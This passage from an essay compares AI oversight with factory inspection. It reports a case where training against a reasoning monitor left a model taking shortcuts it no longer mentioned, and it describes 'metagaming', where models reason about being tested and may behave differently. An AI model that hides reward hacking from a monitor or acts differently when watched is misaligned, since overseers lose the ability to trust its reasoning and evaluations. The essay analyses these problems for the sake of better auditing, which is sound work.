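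A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have recorded a large improvement, but part of it came from shortcuts the monitor could no longer find. These figures show that the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed had become a poor measure of the number it took. They don't give the total number taken, so they aren't enough on their own to tell whether the model cheated more or less overall.

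Google could measure the unmentioned shortcuts only because it could identify them without relying on the model's own account. It gives the incident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. This rule is sensible because training against a monitor can remove the evidence the monitor relies on while leaving the behaviour in place.

### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

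A model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a scratched part stays scratched whether or not anyone inspects it. On its alignment research site, OpenAI describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people might be testing or supervising it. The company found that such reasoning increased across safety tests, capability tests and games, and warns that it may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning as training continues. Metagaming could help a model avoid safeguards, though it isn't harmful in itself.

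This is a good reason to distrust planted tests, especially artificial ones. It is less of a problem for random audits of real use, because if auditors choose conversations after they end, no conversation can contain a clue that it will be sampled. An audit still needs evidence beyond the transcript, since a model that hides a shortcut in a test may also hide it in ordinary work. Railways had a similar problem, and the regulator had to forbid railroads from lowering a speed limit just before a measuring run.

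Models also do work that people cannot judge unaided. An inspector can learn to recognise a stain on leather fairly quickly, but an expert might need weeks to check a long mathematical proof or a large program. If auditors couldn't recognise the errors, their labels would be unreliable, however large the random sample.

Ground truth has to be independent and reliable, but it doesn't have to come from a person's unaided judgement. Software can check some proofs and run programs, and a forecast eventually proves right or wrong. For answers based on documents, the results of Kumar and colleagues suggest that supplying the relevant passages can make a very difficult judgement manageable.

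Labels from a less capable source can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues used small models to label training data for larger ones across 15 language tasks. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1 percent, 4.1 points below the small models, which had been trained specifically for the tasks. Training on the small models' labels raised the larger models' accuracy by 7.4 points, putting them ahead of the small models. The gains were greater when the two models had made different mistakes at the start. Training on correct labels raised accuracy by 11.2 points, and the researchers needed correct answers to measure all these results. For questions such as whether a long-term plan is wise, there may be no correct answers to check against for years, and neither audits nor judges solve that problem.

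AI can also help people check for faults. After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic had two of its models review the software changes that caused it. When given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault that human and automated reviewers had missed, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. A company that refused such help to keep its labels purely human would miss faults it could have caught.

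But Anthropic already knew that those changes contained a fault, so the test was like planting a known defect. The company did not report how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes. People who rely on a strong reviewer may also lose the skill to work without it, as Gan and Gan's model predicts. A practical arrangement is for a person to record a judgement before seeing the AI's comments, then revise that judgement after reading them. The first judgement is an independent label that can reveal the AI's errors, and the revised one is probably the better decision.
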